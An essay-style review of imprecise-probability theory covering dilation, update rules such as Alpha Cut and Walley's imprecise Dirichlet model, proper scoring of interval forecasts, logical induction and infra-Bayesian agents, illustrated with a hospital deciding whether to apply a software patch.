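Before seeing the light, the agent plans to say "works" whatever its colour. No plan can guarantee a lower penalty, because the light may have nothing to do with the patch. If the light turns red, the probability that the patch works could be anything from 0 to 1, since perhaps every patch with a red light fails. The agent then prefers to toss a coin. It would do the same if the light turned green, so it expects from the start to abandon its plan for one with a higher expected penalty.

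Grünwald and Halpern explain the reversal by describing two games against a bookie who chooses the distribution. If the bookie must choose before the light comes on, the agent should keep to its plan. If the bookie can choose after seeing the light, conditioning is right and the agent should toss the coin. The two games are the same for an agent with a single distribution, because the bookie has no choice to make. For the hospital, an ordinary software fault resembles the first game, while an attacker who can read the hospital's monitors and then act resembles the second.

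The reversal can't occur if every observation is possible and the set is "rectangular", meaning that it contains every distribution formed by taking the probabilities of red and green from one member, the patch's chances given red from another and its chances given green from a third. The set in the example isn't rectangular. In one of its distributions, every patch with a red light fails, and in another, every patch with a green light fails. Combining these gives a distribution in which every patch fails, which contradicts the 2/3. Adding all the missing combinations would make the agent consistent over time, but it would also make the set vacuous, so the set would no longer reflect the 2/3, which was the only thing the agent knew.

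An agent can instead commit to its original plan, or keep counting the value it would have received in cases the evidence has ruled out.

### Calibrated updates that are as narrow as possible

Grünwald and Halpern also ask which update rules are calibrated. They consider all the occasions on which an agent ends up with the same updated set. The rule is calibrated if the frequencies on those occasions match some distribution in that set, whichever distribution in the original set is true. A rule that always returns the set of all distributions (the vacuous answer) is calibrated, so they also define a stricter standard. A rule is sharply calibrated if it is calibrated and no other calibrated rule gives sets that are never wider and sometimes narrower.

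Their theorem concerns update rules in which the agent sorts the possible observations into groups and conditions only on which group the actual observation falls in. Giving each observation its own group is standard conditioning, and putting them all in one group means ignoring the observation. For any convex set of distributions, some grouping that depends on the set gives a sharply calibrated rule. If the set is also rectangular, standard conditioning is sharply calibrated.

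In the status-light example, the sharply calibrated rule is to ignore the light and keep the probability of 2/3. In the sensor example, it is to ignore the report and keep 0.5. This supports the critics of dilation, but only if an examiner judges all the forecasts together. Dawid's examiner could instead pick out the occasions when the sensor reports heads. If the sensor is always right, the coin lands heads on all of them, and the examiner would find the forecast of 0.5 badly miscalibrated. The interval from 0 to 1 would pass this test, although it gives no information.

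### Beliefs that never narrow

Sometimes conditioning leaves beliefs unchanged when they ought to narrow. Suppose an agent knows nothing about a coin's chance of landing heads. It uses a set of beta distributions, a common family of prior beliefs about such a chance. A beta distribution has a mean t and a strength s, which can be read as the number of earlier tosses the belief is worth. After h heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

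(st + h) / (s + n).

If the set contains every beta distribution, some of them change very little in response to evidence. With t = 0.001 and s = 1,000,000, the probability of heads is still only 0.0011 after 100 heads in a row, and other members give even lower values. Still others give values close to 1 after any number of tails. The interval therefore stays at 0 to 1 after any number of tosses, a problem known as belief inertia.

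A narrower starting interval can also fail to move in response to evidence. Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, point out that an interval from 0.1 to 0.9 won't move if the distributions that set its endpoints don't respond to evidence.

Joyce accepts inertia in cases like the unknown coin, but Vallinder argues that Joyce's view leads to inertia in almost every case. Joyce holds that an agent's set should contain every distribution compatible with its evidence. Before the agent has any evidence, the set therefore contains nearly all distributions, including those that new evidence would barely change. Vallinder concludes that the agent must rely partly on subjective judgement to choose its starting set. This weakens one of the main arguments against exact probabilities, that choosing them goes beyond the evidence.

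### Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model

In 1996, Walley proposed a starting set that can learn. He used Dirichlet distributions, which extend beta distributions to more than two outcomes, and fixed their strength s while letting their means take every value. NC State (2022) describes this set as "almost vacuous" in lecture slides. After n observations, of which n_k were of type k, the probability that the next one is of type k lies between

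n_k / (n + s) and (n_k + s) / (n + s).

The lower value is calculated by counting all s imaginary earlier observations as other types, and the upper value by counting them all as type k. Before any coin tosses, the probability of heads is between 0 and 1. After 6 heads in 10 tosses, with s = 2, it is between 6/12 = 0.50 and 8/12 = 0.67. The width of the interval is s / (n + s), which shrinks towards zero as the number of observations, n, grows.

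The interval for one outcome doesn't depend on how finely the agent divides the others. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) presents Walley's example of a bag of marbles from which someone draws blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. With s = 2, the probability that the next marble is red is between 0.125 and 0.375, however many colours the agent thinks possible. A Bayesian with a flat Dirichlet prior would give red a probability of 2/9 with three possible colours and 2/17 with eleven.

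This learning depends on the assumption that no starting belief carries more weight than s observations. The set is vacuous about the next toss, but not about whether the first two tosses will differ. Under a prior with mean t, the probability that they differ is 2t(1 − t) × s / (s + 1), which is at most 1/3 when s = 2. An agent meant to start with no knowledge would therefore sell a ticket that pays 1 if the tosses differ for any price above 1/3, although with a fair coin the ticket is worth 1/2. A larger s reduces this error but also makes the agent learn more slowly.

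The choice of s can also determine an action. Suppose the hospital's system uses the supplier's record of 200 patches, which includes 172 successes and 12 cases of harm. With s = 2, applying the new patch beats testing it by between 0.37 and 0.85, so all the decision rules favor applying it. With s = 4, the difference ranges from −0.08 to 0.88, and maximin selects testing. Maximin switches at about s = 3.6, and the record doesn't show which value of s is right. Still, s is a single number that engineers can vary and check, so it is easier to examine than a full prior distribution.

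### Replacing conditioning

Other researchers have proposed different update rules. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* cites dilation as a reason to seek rules that make beliefs more precise whatever the agent learns. Conditioning can't guarantee this for an experiment with finitely many results. An event's lowest present probability comes from a distribution in the set, and under that distribution it is an average of the event's probabilities after each possible result. At least one result must leave it no higher than before, so the lower end of the interval can't rise after every result.

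The Alpha Cut rule, which the philosopher Seamus Bradley has defended, discards distributions that predicted the evidence badly. If the best distribution in the set gave the evidence a probability of m, the agent removes any that gave it less than α × m and conditions the rest on the evidence. This lets an agent that starts with a vacuous set learn. With α = 0.75, an agent that sees one toss land heads removes every distribution with a chance of heads below 0.75. But Peden and colleagues object that a single toss shouldn't rule out a fair coin, let alone one with a 0.7 chance of heads. Alpha Cut also doesn't prevent dilation in the sensor example, because every distribution gave the report the same probability.

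Calibration-based updating comes from the philosophers Henry Kyburg and Jon Williamson. The agent derives its probability interval from known frequencies, preferring those for the most relevant group. For example, someone who knows that a swan is Australian should judge how likely it is to be white from the share of Australian swans that are white, not the share of all swans. If the agent has only a record of coin tosses, it uses a confidence interval, which is computed by a method whose intervals contain the true chance of heads at a stated rate. For 6 heads in 10 tosses and a rate of at least 50 percent, the interval is about 0.44 to 0.74.

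Peden and colleagues compared these rules in a betting game. In each round, a player saw four tosses of a coin with a fixed, unknown bias, and could then bet on the next toss or abstain. A computer drew a price δ at random between 0 and 1. A ticket on heads cost δ, a ticket on tails cost 1 − δ, and the winning ticket paid 1. Each test had 1,000 rounds, and players remembered all earlier tosses. The coins had chances of heads of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

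The standard Bayesian player, called Stan, started with a flat prior and maximised expected profit. The players with intervals used an "Optimist" rule, which weights a bet's highest expected profit by 3/4 and its lowest by 1/4. One of them conditioned a set of beta distributions whose initial probabilities of heads ranged from 0.01 to 0.99, and another applied Alpha Cut to the same set with α = 0.75.

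These two players earned about the same, matching Stan on the moderately biased coins but earning less on the extreme ones. A variant of Alpha Cut that used only the interval for the more frequent outcome caught up on the extreme coins but did worse on the other three. A calibration-based player, which three of the researchers had tested earlier, matched Stan even though it started from the interval 0 to 1. It did best with a confidence level of only 50 percent, which they say its supporters would almost never use in science.

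The table compares the probabilities of heads under each method. The Alpha Cut figures are for the version in the study.

| Record | Stan | Imprecise Dirichlet model, s = 2 | Alpha Cut | Calibration-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head in 1 toss | 0.67 | 0.33 to 1 | 0.74 to 0.99 | 0.25 to 1 |
| 146 heads in 292 | 0.50 | 0.497 to 0.503 | 0.47 to 0.63 | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| 292 heads in 292 | 0.997 | 0.993 to 1 | 0.75 to 0.998 | 0.995 to 1 |

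Alpha Cut's lower limit barely moves between 1 head and 292 heads, which Peden and colleagues call local inertia. This result depends on their implementation of the rule, in which the player raises the lower end of its interval for the next toss to 0.75 times the upper end. If the player had instead compared how well each chance of heads predicted the whole record, 292 heads would have ruled out every chance of heads below about 0.999.

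The same implementation also makes the player's beliefs about heads and tails inconsistent, because it cuts each interval separately. After three heads and one tail, the player's lower probabilities are 0.736 for heads and 0.721 for tails. Even under maximin, the player would pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads and 0.60 for one that pays 1 on tails, and so lose 0.20 however the coin lands. Peden and colleagues use a similar example, with the Optimist rule, to show that Alpha Cut is incoherent. But under that rule, the player that uses ordinary conditioning would value the two tickets at about 0.75 and 0.73, and would also buy both.

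### What the betting game shows about imprecision

Peden and colleagues call the trade-off behind these results the "ambiguity dilemma", because a player whose set is wide enough to express ignorance learns too slowly to bet well. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, by Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, used an earlier version of the game to test nine decision rules for players with sets of distributions. It reports that none did better than Stan, who was also better at avoiding net losses. Players that abstained when unsure missed early winnings that would have covered their later losses, which is a problem for the view that wide intervals are the cautious choice.

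However, the game suits Stan, because his flat prior treats all biases as equally likely and the five coins' biases are spread evenly over the range. If the biases came from a flat distribution, no player could expect to earn more than Stan.

The slow learning also comes partly from the chosen set, whose extreme members have a strength of 100 tosses, compared with 2 in the imprecise Dirichlet model. In one of the study's examples, a coin has landed heads 8 times in 9 and δ is 0.7. The imprecise player's interval is still 0.08 to 0.98, and it bets on tails. With a strength of 2, the interval would be 0.73 to 0.91, and the same player would bet on heads, as Stan does. Peden and colleagues accept that a set that learns faster would earn more, but say it would represent ignorance less well. Yet Walley's set starts with a wider interval for the next toss than theirs, although its faster learning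 comes with unsupported beliefs about other questions, such as whether two tosses will differ.

Both replacements have a drawback that the profits don't measure. An agent that departs from conditioning can accept a series of bets over time that together guarantee a loss. Conditioning every distribution avoids this under only some decision rules. Bradley suggests that an Alpha Cut agent could judge whole sequences of choices instead of single ones. Peden and colleagues reply that it would then have to remember its past decisions, which Stan doesn't need to do. This would be hard for a person making choices over many years, but much easier for a hospital system that already keeps a log.

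## Eliciting honest interval forecasts, 2012 to 2025

Peden and colleagues programmed the players in their betting game, so they knew each player's interval. A hospital that asks an outside engineer or a supplier's AI system how likely a patch is to work sees only the answer. If the answer is a range, the forecaster may have narrowed it to look knowledgeable or widened it to avoid blame.

*Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities for a Medical Expert System* (2013) converts each range an expert gives into a single number so that the Brier score can be applied. But the score then can't show whether the original ranges were too wide or too narrow.

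### Three beliefs and one report

The Brier score gives a forecaster with an exact belief a reason to report it. Suppose three forecasters must each report a single probability of rain, and each chooses the report with the lowest worst-case expected penalty. The table lists this penalty for four possible reports.

| Belief | Report 0.4 | Report 0.5 | Report 0.6 | Report 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
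| Exactly 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

All three forecasters report 0.5, so their reports don't show how their beliefs differ. A report of 0.5 receives a penalty of 0.25 whether or not it rains, and every other report has a higher expected penalty under some probability the forecaster considers possible.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues prove the general result in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*. Every continuous, strictly proper scoring rule has one "equalizer" report, which receives the same score whatever happens. A maximin forecaster gives that report if it lies within their range of probabilities, and otherwise gives the end of the range nearest to it. The hospital's system, which assigns a probability of 0.70 to 0.98 to the patch working, would therefore report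 0.70.

The equalizer is 0.5 for the Brier score but about 0.58 for another strictly proper score in the same paper. The forecasts also depend on which questions are asked. Under the Brier score, a system with vacuous beliefs about the patch reports 0.5 for both "harm" and "harm or no effect", which implies probabilities of 0.5 for harm, 0 for no effect and 0.5 for success. If it forecasts the three outcomes separately, it reports one third for each.

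Other decision rules preserve more information. E-admissibility lets the forecaster report any probability in their set but no others, and maximality also permits any number in between. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, describe a coin from a factory that makes only coins with a 1/4 or a 3/4 chance of heads. E-admissibility permits reports of 1/4 and 3/4, while maximality permits any number from 1/4 to 3/4. The forecaster still submits only one number. The examiner could ask for the other permitted numbers, but a score for the submitted one gives the forecaster no reason to list them truthfully.

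### Why no single penalty works

An examiner could instead let forecasters report ranges and look for a penalty that makes honesty pay. Suppose exact forecasts keep the Brier score, and the report "0.2 to 0.8" costs the same whether or not it rains. There are three possibilities:

- If it costs 0.30, a forecaster with that range does better by saying 0.5, which costs 0.25 either way.
- If it costs 0.20, a forecaster who believes exactly 0.5 does better by claiming the range.
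- If it costs 0.25, the two reports always cost the same, and neither forecaster has a reason to prefer the honest one.

Unequal penalties don't help. Suppose the range gets a penalty of x if it rains and y if it doesn't. If √x + √y is above 1, some exact forecast gets a lower penalty in both cases. If the sum is below 1, some exact forecast gets a higher penalty in both cases. If the sum equals 1, the range gets the same penalties as an exact forecast of √y. For example, penalties of 0.09 for rain and 0.49 for a dry day are those of an exact forecast of 0.7.

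In 2012, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved that no strictly proper score for imprecise probabilities exists. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler generalise the theorem slightly and apply it to a view held by some philosophers, that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy, or closeness to the truth. The theorem shows that the following assumptions can't all hold if imprecise beliefs are sometimes rational:

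1. Extensionality: a belief's inaccuracy depends only on the belief and on whether the proposition is true.
2. Continuity: similar beliefs are similarly inaccurate.
3. Quantifiability: inaccuracy is a single non-negative number.
4. Admissibility: if belief d is at least as accurate as belief c whatever the truth, an agent that regards c as rational must also regard d as rational.
5. Strict immodesty: a rational agent regards only its own belief as rational.

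In the rain example, suppose "0.2 to 0.8" and 0.5 are equally accurate whether or not it rains. Admissibility then requires an agent that regards one as rational to regard the other as rational too, but strict immodesty forbids regarding both as rational.

Miriam Schoenfield reached a related conclusion in 2017. As Anna Mahtani's chapter *Imprecise Probabilities* summarises it, if a measure of accuracy meets certain conditions, nobody can consistently hold both that accuracy is all that matters and that imprecise beliefs are sometimes required, or even permitted. In *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield note that one version of the result needs only extensionality and admissibility, so it also covers measures of accuracy that aren't single numbers.

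Someone who puts the probability that a coin lands heads between 0.2 and 0.8 has the same range for tails, so the range must be equally accurate however the coin lands. The same is true of a probability of 0.5. If the range were more accurate than 0.5, it would be more accurate for both results, and 0.5 would be a poor belief even about a coin known to be fair.

### What the results imply about belief

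According to Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, the philosophers Richard Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb take the theorem as a further reason to reject imprecise belief. James Joyce would instead give up quantifiability. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would give up strict immodesty, and they propose measures of accuracy under which an agent can regard some beliefs other than its own as rational. They find strict immodesty too demanding because, if Jules thinks rain has a probability of 0.9 and Jim thinks 0.901, it requires each to regard the other's belief as irrational.

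Builes and colleagues doubt that giving up a single accuracy score solves the problem. One natural alternative is to measure a range by the accuracies of all the exact beliefs in it, and to rank it above another belief only if all of those accuracies are higher. A range is then never more or less accurate than an exact belief it contains. They imagine Delia, whose evidence supports a probability of 0.1 for intelligent life on other planets. She would enjoy believing in aliens, so she moves from 0.1 to the range 0 to 1, and from there to 0.9. Neither step makes her belief less accurate by this standard, even though she has gone from 0.1 to 0.9 without any new evidence.

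The same weakness affects beliefs about known chances. If "0 to 1" is as accurate as 0.5 for a fair coin, accuracy is no reason to match a belief to the coin's known chance. Builes and colleagues therefore judge beliefs by the guesses they allow. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.6 must guess "rain" if asked to choose. If they widened that to a range of 0.2 to 0.8, they could also guess "dry", which their original belief implies is less likely to be right. They therefore have a reason not to widen an exact belief without evidence. But Builes and colleagues find no accuracy-based reason against narrowing a range to a number inside it, so their approach doesn't show that someone with a range should keep it.

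In *Evaluating imprecise forecasts*, Jason Konek (2023) defends imprecision by measuring two kinds of error in an agent's judgements about which gambles are desirable. The agent can wrongly judge a gamble desirable, or it can fail to recognise a desirable one, and the penalty averages the two errors. For example, a system makes the first error if it judges applying the patch desirable and the patch does harm, and the second if it withholds judgement and the patch works. If false judgements count for more than missed ones, a cautious set of beliefs can be better than an exact probability.

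However, Builes and colleagues point out that under Konek's measures, an exact belief is sometimes less accurate than an alternative however things turn out, so an agent that values accuracy in this way should sometimes not match its belief to a known chance. Konek aims to show that for any coherent set of desirable gambles, one can construct a score that makes it admissible. That would help defend imprecise belief, but an examiner who doesn't yet know a forecaster's set can't choose the score to suit it.

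I think the impossibility results are a serious problem for anyone who wants to justify imprecise belief by accuracy alone, but much less of one for Walley's theory, which justifies a range by the evidence for it and the bets it supports. We can't tell from a single outcome, such as whether the patch works, how much anyone knew beforehand.

### Telling the forecaster how the hospital will decide

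In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Anurag Singh, Siu Lun Chau and Krikamol Muandet ask whether a decision-maker can help by explaining what they will do with a range. They begin with no explanation. They call a score proper if an honest report has at least as good an expected score as any other report under every distribution in the forecaster's set. They show that only a constant score passes this test:

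1. A forecaster with vacuous beliefs allows for certain rain and for a certain dry day. To be proper, the score must therefore reward "0 to 1" at least as well as any other report in both cases.
2. A forecaster who believes exactly 0.6 can then always do at least as well by saying "0 to 1".
3. Honesty is best for that forecaster only if 0.6 scores exactly the same as "0 to 1" in both cases. The same argument applies to any other range.

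Under this argument, a score can still penalize a forecaster when an outcome they declared impossible occurs. Apart from this small exception, the reward may depend on the weather but not on the forecast, so it gives the forecaster no reason to be honest.

Next, the decision-maker announces how they will choose when different actions are best under different distributions in a report. They might average each action's expected values across the distributions, or use the lowest, as maximin does. The forecaster receives a fixed fee plus a share of the payoff from the chosen action, and evaluates this payment by the same rule. If the hospital announces maximin, an honest report of the credal set for the patch leads it to test, which is also the action the forecaster thinks best. No false report can lead to a better action by the forecaster's standard, so the score is proper.

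The scoring rule isn't strictly proper, though, because the forecaster receives the same payment for reporting the single distribution (0.70, 0.10, 0.20), which also leads the hospital to test. If the hospital averages the ends of a range and pays by the Brier score, someone who believes 0.4 to 0.6 can report 0.5 instead. This doesn't lower the forecaster's payment and saves the work of finding two bounds, but it hides the uncertainty from anyone else who uses the forecast.

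Singh and colleagues prove that this happens with any announced rule that is Pareto efficient, meaning it never overturns a preference shared by every distribution in the report. Their proof also covers an earlier family of Konek's scores, which use a weighted average of the best and worst expected values.

### Maximin scoring

Fröhlich and Williamson study the maximin version in more detail. Their sets mainly describe variation in the data rather than ignorance, as when patches might succeed at different rates in different types of hospital. They apply maximin to the reported set to choose an action, then score that action by its worst expected loss over the set that describes the data.

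Reporting the true set is always among the best options, but every loss function has some set for which a single distribution does equally well. When each forecast leads to a unique best action, one such distribution is the member of the set under which that action does worst. For the patch, that distribution is (0.70, 0.10, 0.20), where the best available expectation is 3.1.

With three or more actions, a full set of distributions can do better than any single distribution. In Dalrymple's bet, the full set leads a maximin agent to choose the die, while any single distribution leads it to bet on the coin, a bet that could be certain to lose.

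Fröhlich and Williamson also prove that for any false report, there is a decision problem in which the true set does strictly better. Suppose an investor with no other interest in the patch can pay 0.15 for a ticket worth 1 if the patch does harm. Under the report (0.70, 0.10, 0.20), the ticket's expected value is 0.20, so the investor buys it. Under the true set, its lowest expected value is 0.02, so a maximin investor declines. A distribution chosen for the hospital's decision can therefore mislead someone facing a different decision. A forecaster who doesn't know how people will use a forecast has a better reason to report the whole range.

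### Choosing the weights at random

Singh and colleagues use this uncertainty to make their score strictly proper. The decision-maker announces only how they will draw the rule, and draws it after receiving the report. For a range from q₁ to q₂, they might choose a weight λ at random between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and use the single forecast

(1 − λ)q₁ + λq₂.

Suppose the forecaster pays the Brier penalty on that number and believes the probability of rain is between p₁ and p₂. Singh and colleagues assume that the forecaster judges the penalty for each λ by applying the same weight to their own bounds, so that their probability of rain is (1 − λ)p₁ + λp₂. If a is the error in the reported lower bound and b the error in the upper one, the extra expected penalty for a false report is

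(a² + ab + b²) / 3.

This is zero only if both errors are zero, so the forecaster does best by reporting both bounds honestly. The table shows the penalties for a belief of 0.4 to 0.6, which Singh and colleagues use in their simulation. The last column gives the average penalty over all values of λ. For these reports, that average is the same whether or not it rains.

| Report | Expected penalty if the forecaster uses the drawn weight | Average penalty actually paid |
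|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 0.4 to 0.6, the honest report | 0.2467 | 0.2533 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.2500 | 0.2633 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.3000 | 0.3333 |

The honest report is best in the middle column but not in the last one. Drawing a number from a range adds random error, so the average penalty is always higher than for the range's midpoint, by one twelfth of the squared width. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Singh and colleagues, because they define the forecaster's expected score by the middle column, but it shows that the theorem depends on that assumption. The weight is random and carries no information about the weather. For a forecaster who keeps to their own set and averages over the draw, 0.5 has a lower expected penalty than the honest report under every distribution in the set. Maximin, E-admissibility and maximality would then all reject the honest report.

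Even a forecaster who accepts the assumption gains little by reporting an honest interval. Reporting 0.5 instead of the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the expected penalty by only 0.0033, which may be too little to justify the effort of working out two bounds.

The score also requires each belief to have a different best action. The hospital has only three actions, so it can't tell two sets apart if applying the patch is best under every distribution in both. If it pays the forecaster a share of its results, it would also have to act on the weights it draws. A draw that puts most of the weight on (0.98, 0, 0.02) would lead it to apply the patch untested, which a cautious hospital wouldn't want. It could avoid this by paying a separate Brier-based reward and choosing its action by maximin.

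### Asking for prices

A more direct method is to ask forecasters for the buying and selling prices in Walley's theory. For "works", they would answer 0.70 and 0.98 if they had no reason to misstate their prices. But forecasters who name the highest price they would pay may have to pay it, so they have a reason to name a lower one.

The hospital can remove this motive by drawing a price t at random between 0 and 1 and selling the forecaster the ticket at t whenever t is no higher than the price they named. If they name b and the patch works with probability p, their expected gain is

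pb − b²/2.

A maximin forecaster judges each report by its expected gain at the lowest p, which is 0.70. That gain is 0.245 if they name 0.70 and 0.240 if they name either 0.60 or 0.80, so they do best by reporting honestly. The hospital has to fund the gain, which averages about 0.36 per ticket if the patch works with probability 0.86, and less if the probability is lower.

A similar offer to buy tickets from the forecaster elicits the upper price of 0.98. But a forecaster who considers both offers together can use one trade to insure the other, because buying and selling the same ticket offset each other. They do best by naming 0.70 for both prices, which raises their worst expected gain from about 0.25 to 0.29. Their answers then no longer reveal the upper bound, as also happens under the Brier score. The hospital can avoid this by putting the buying and selling questions to different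 people who have the same evidence but don't pool their winnings.

Forecasters also have reason to distort their prices if they might trade with someone better informed. Schervish and colleagues consider an opponent who already knows the outcome and can take either side of a bet. Suppose the hospital's system assigns probability 0.86 to "works" and must name a single price for a bet that pays 1 if the patch works. At a price of 0.86, its expected loss is about 0.24, because the opponent always picks the winning side. At a price of 1, it loses only if the patch fails, so its expected loss falls to 0.14. A price of 1 is best for any probability above one half, so it reveals only that the system's probability is in that range.

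Posting separate buying and selling prices makes the system safer but reveals even less about its beliefs. It can guarantee that it loses nothing by offering to buy at 0 and sell at 1, which gives a vacuous interval whatever it believes. A wide spread can therefore come from guarding against an informed trader as well as from weak evidence about the patch.

### Questioning an expert or a language model

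An exact forecast doesn't show how sure an expert is, so the hospital can score exact forecasts for accuracy and ask separately for bounds, along with the records and assumptions behind them. Over many cases, it can check the bounds with Höltgen's test of imprecise calibration, as long as it also considers how wide they are.

Payment can distort even an exact report if the money is worth more to the expert in some outcomes. Schervish and colleagues mention a forecaster whose report depends on the currency of the payment, because exchange rates vary with the outcome. If avoiding a penalty matters twice as much to an engineer when the patch works, the Brier score gives her an incentive to report a probability of about 0.92 that it works when she believes 0.86. Small payments whose value doesn't depend on whether the patch works reduce the problem.

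Training a language model to give ranges usually rewards it for lowering its average penalty, which corresponds to the last column of the table above. Under the randomised score, the model would therefore learn to replace "0.4 to 0.6" with 0.5. Asking the model to be honest about its range wouldn't change that incentive.

The one-sided prices suggest a possible alternative. Suppose developers have records from three types of hospital where patches worked 70, 86 and 98 percent of the time. They could train one copy of the model to name buying prices and another to name selling prices, scoring each copy by its average gain on the type of hospital where it does worst. If the copies can't tell which type a case comes from, the best buying price is 0.70 and the best selling price is 0.98. With ordinary training on the average gain across all the records, both copies would learn the overall success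 rate. The range from 0.70 to 0.98 would describe differences between the hospitals in the records, but it could still be too narrow for a new kind of hospital.

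## Learning agents whose hypotheses are incomplete, 2016 to 2026

Bounds drawn from three types of hospital may be wrong for a fourth. Every learning agent faces a version of this problem, because the usual guarantees for learning depend on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Evidence will normally move a Bayesian agent's beliefs towards the truth if this assumption holds, but otherwise the agent may grow more and more confident of something false.

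Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that realizability is unrealistic for agents that act in the physical world, because the world is computationally far more complex than any such agent. A set of hypotheses that included an exact description of the world would be too large to use. The hospital's system also has to model itself, since its actions change the network, and it may have to model attackers' software that is as capable as its own.

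Two learning agents can't easily model each other. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, call this the grain of truth problem. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game many times, and each assumes that the other always makes the same move. A good way to learn against such an opponent is to watch its moves and respond to them, but a player who does that doesn't always make the same move. If both learn this way, each falls outside the other's hypotheses. They could add this strategy to their hypotheses, but the best strategy against the larger set may fall outside it again.

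One common response to incomplete hypotheses is agnostic learning, which assumes nothing about the environment and requires only that the agent do about as well as the best strategy in a given class. Kosoy and Pathak report that agnostic learning is often computationally intractable even for problems whose realizable version is easy. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards, agnostic learning usually needs an impractical amount of data.

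### Prices for mathematical claims

A bounded agent faces the same difficulty in a purer form in mathematics. Take the claim that some very distant digit of π is 7. Only one answer is logically possible, so strict coherence requires a price of 0 or 1 for a ticket on the claim. An agent that can't calculate the digit doesn't know which price is right, and 0.1 seems sensible.

*Logical Induction* (2016) presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities over time. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain it as a stock market in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. On a day when the agent's probability for the sentence is 50 percent, anyone may buy shares from it or sell shares to it for 50 cents each. The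 agent is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader using an efficient method can make unlimited profits from it while risking only limited losses.

Many guarantees follow from this condition. If the prices for a long series of claims about digits of π stayed at 0.3, a trader could sell tickets on all of them and gain about 0.2 on each, so the prices must move towards 0.1. A logical inductor also learns patterns in which sentences are true, often long before it could check those sentences. It also learns to hold accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs.

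On any given day, though, the prices are at most a partial prevision in de Finetti's sense. The algorithm has considered only finitely many sentences, and their prices may still be incoherent. For instance, it could price a claim at 0.6 and its negation at 0.5 until trading forces a correction. The prices form a complete and coherent probability distribution only in the limit. The condition also doesn't limit how long corrections take, since it allows a trader to make any finite profit first.

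### Hypotheses that leave gaps

Logical induction makes forecasts but doesn't choose actions. In their 2020 *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Alexander Appel (writing as Diffractor) and Vanessa Kosoy began a theory for agents that do both. They start from the idea that an agent may learn some property of its environment even if it can't learn the whole truth about it. A hypothesis is therefore a credal set containing every distribution with that property.

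Suppose an agent watches a sequence of bits in which every odd-numbered bit is 0 and the even-numbered bits may be anything. The hypothesis that describes this pattern contains every distribution over sequences that gives probability 1 to all the odd-numbered bits being 0. A ticket that pays 1 if the next odd-numbered bit is 0 has a lower expectation of 1 under this hypothesis. A ticket that pays 1 if the next even-numbered bit is 0 has a lower expectation of 0 and an upper expectation of 1.

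A Bayesian might fill the gap by treating the even bits as tosses of a fair coin. This can go wrong when the agent compares hypotheses. Suppose the even bits are in fact always 1, and the agent has a second hypothesis that predicts them correctly but gives each odd bit only a 60 percent chance of being 0. For each pair of bits, the first hypothesis gives the data a probability of 0.5 and the second gives them 0.6. After 100 pairs, the evidence favours the second by about 80 million to one. The agent then gives the next odd bit a 60 percent chance of being 0, although every odd bit so far has been 0. It could avoid this with a third hypothesis that combined the first's prediction for the odd bits with the second's for the even bits, but a bounded agent can't hold every such combination. The credal set doesn't constrain the even bits, so they can't be evidence against it.

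The agent uses maximin to choose an action. Diffractor and Vanessa call the imaginary opponent who picks the worst environment "Murphy". If no real opponent exists, the agent will usually do better than its guaranteed value.

### Remembering what did not happen

A maximin agent that conditions each distribution separately may abandon a good plan, as the status-light example showed. Diffractor and Vanessa found that sets of distributions don't hold enough information to prevent this, so they added two numbers to each distribution. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give a version for finite problems. An affine measure, or a-measure, consists of a distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, neither of them negative. It gives a gamble f the value

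a(f) = λE_μ(f) + b.

An infradistribution is a set of a-measures that meets certain technical conditions. Its lower expectation for f is the smallest value of a(f) for any a in the set. If every a-measure in the set has λ = 1 and b = 0, this is Walley's lower expectation over a credal set.

Let L be 1 on the histories that fit a new observation and 0 on the rest, and let g be the payoff of the agent's plan. The update has two steps:

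1. Replace each (λμ, b) with (λμL, b + λE_μ[(1 − L)g]). This removes the histories that the observation has ruled out, and adds to the offset what the plan would have earned in them.
2. Shift and rescale all the values so that a payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a payoff of 1 is worth 1.

Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate the need for the offset with two environments in which the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In COPY, the agent earns 1 for naming the side that landed up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has no probabilities for the two environments. It plans to say "tails" after tails, which earns 1 in COPY and makes no difference in REVERSE HEADS, and must decide what to say after heads.

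| What to say after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads", valued before the toss | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails", valued before the toss | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "Heads", after ordinary conditioning | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Tails", after ordinary conditioning | 0 | 1 | 0 |

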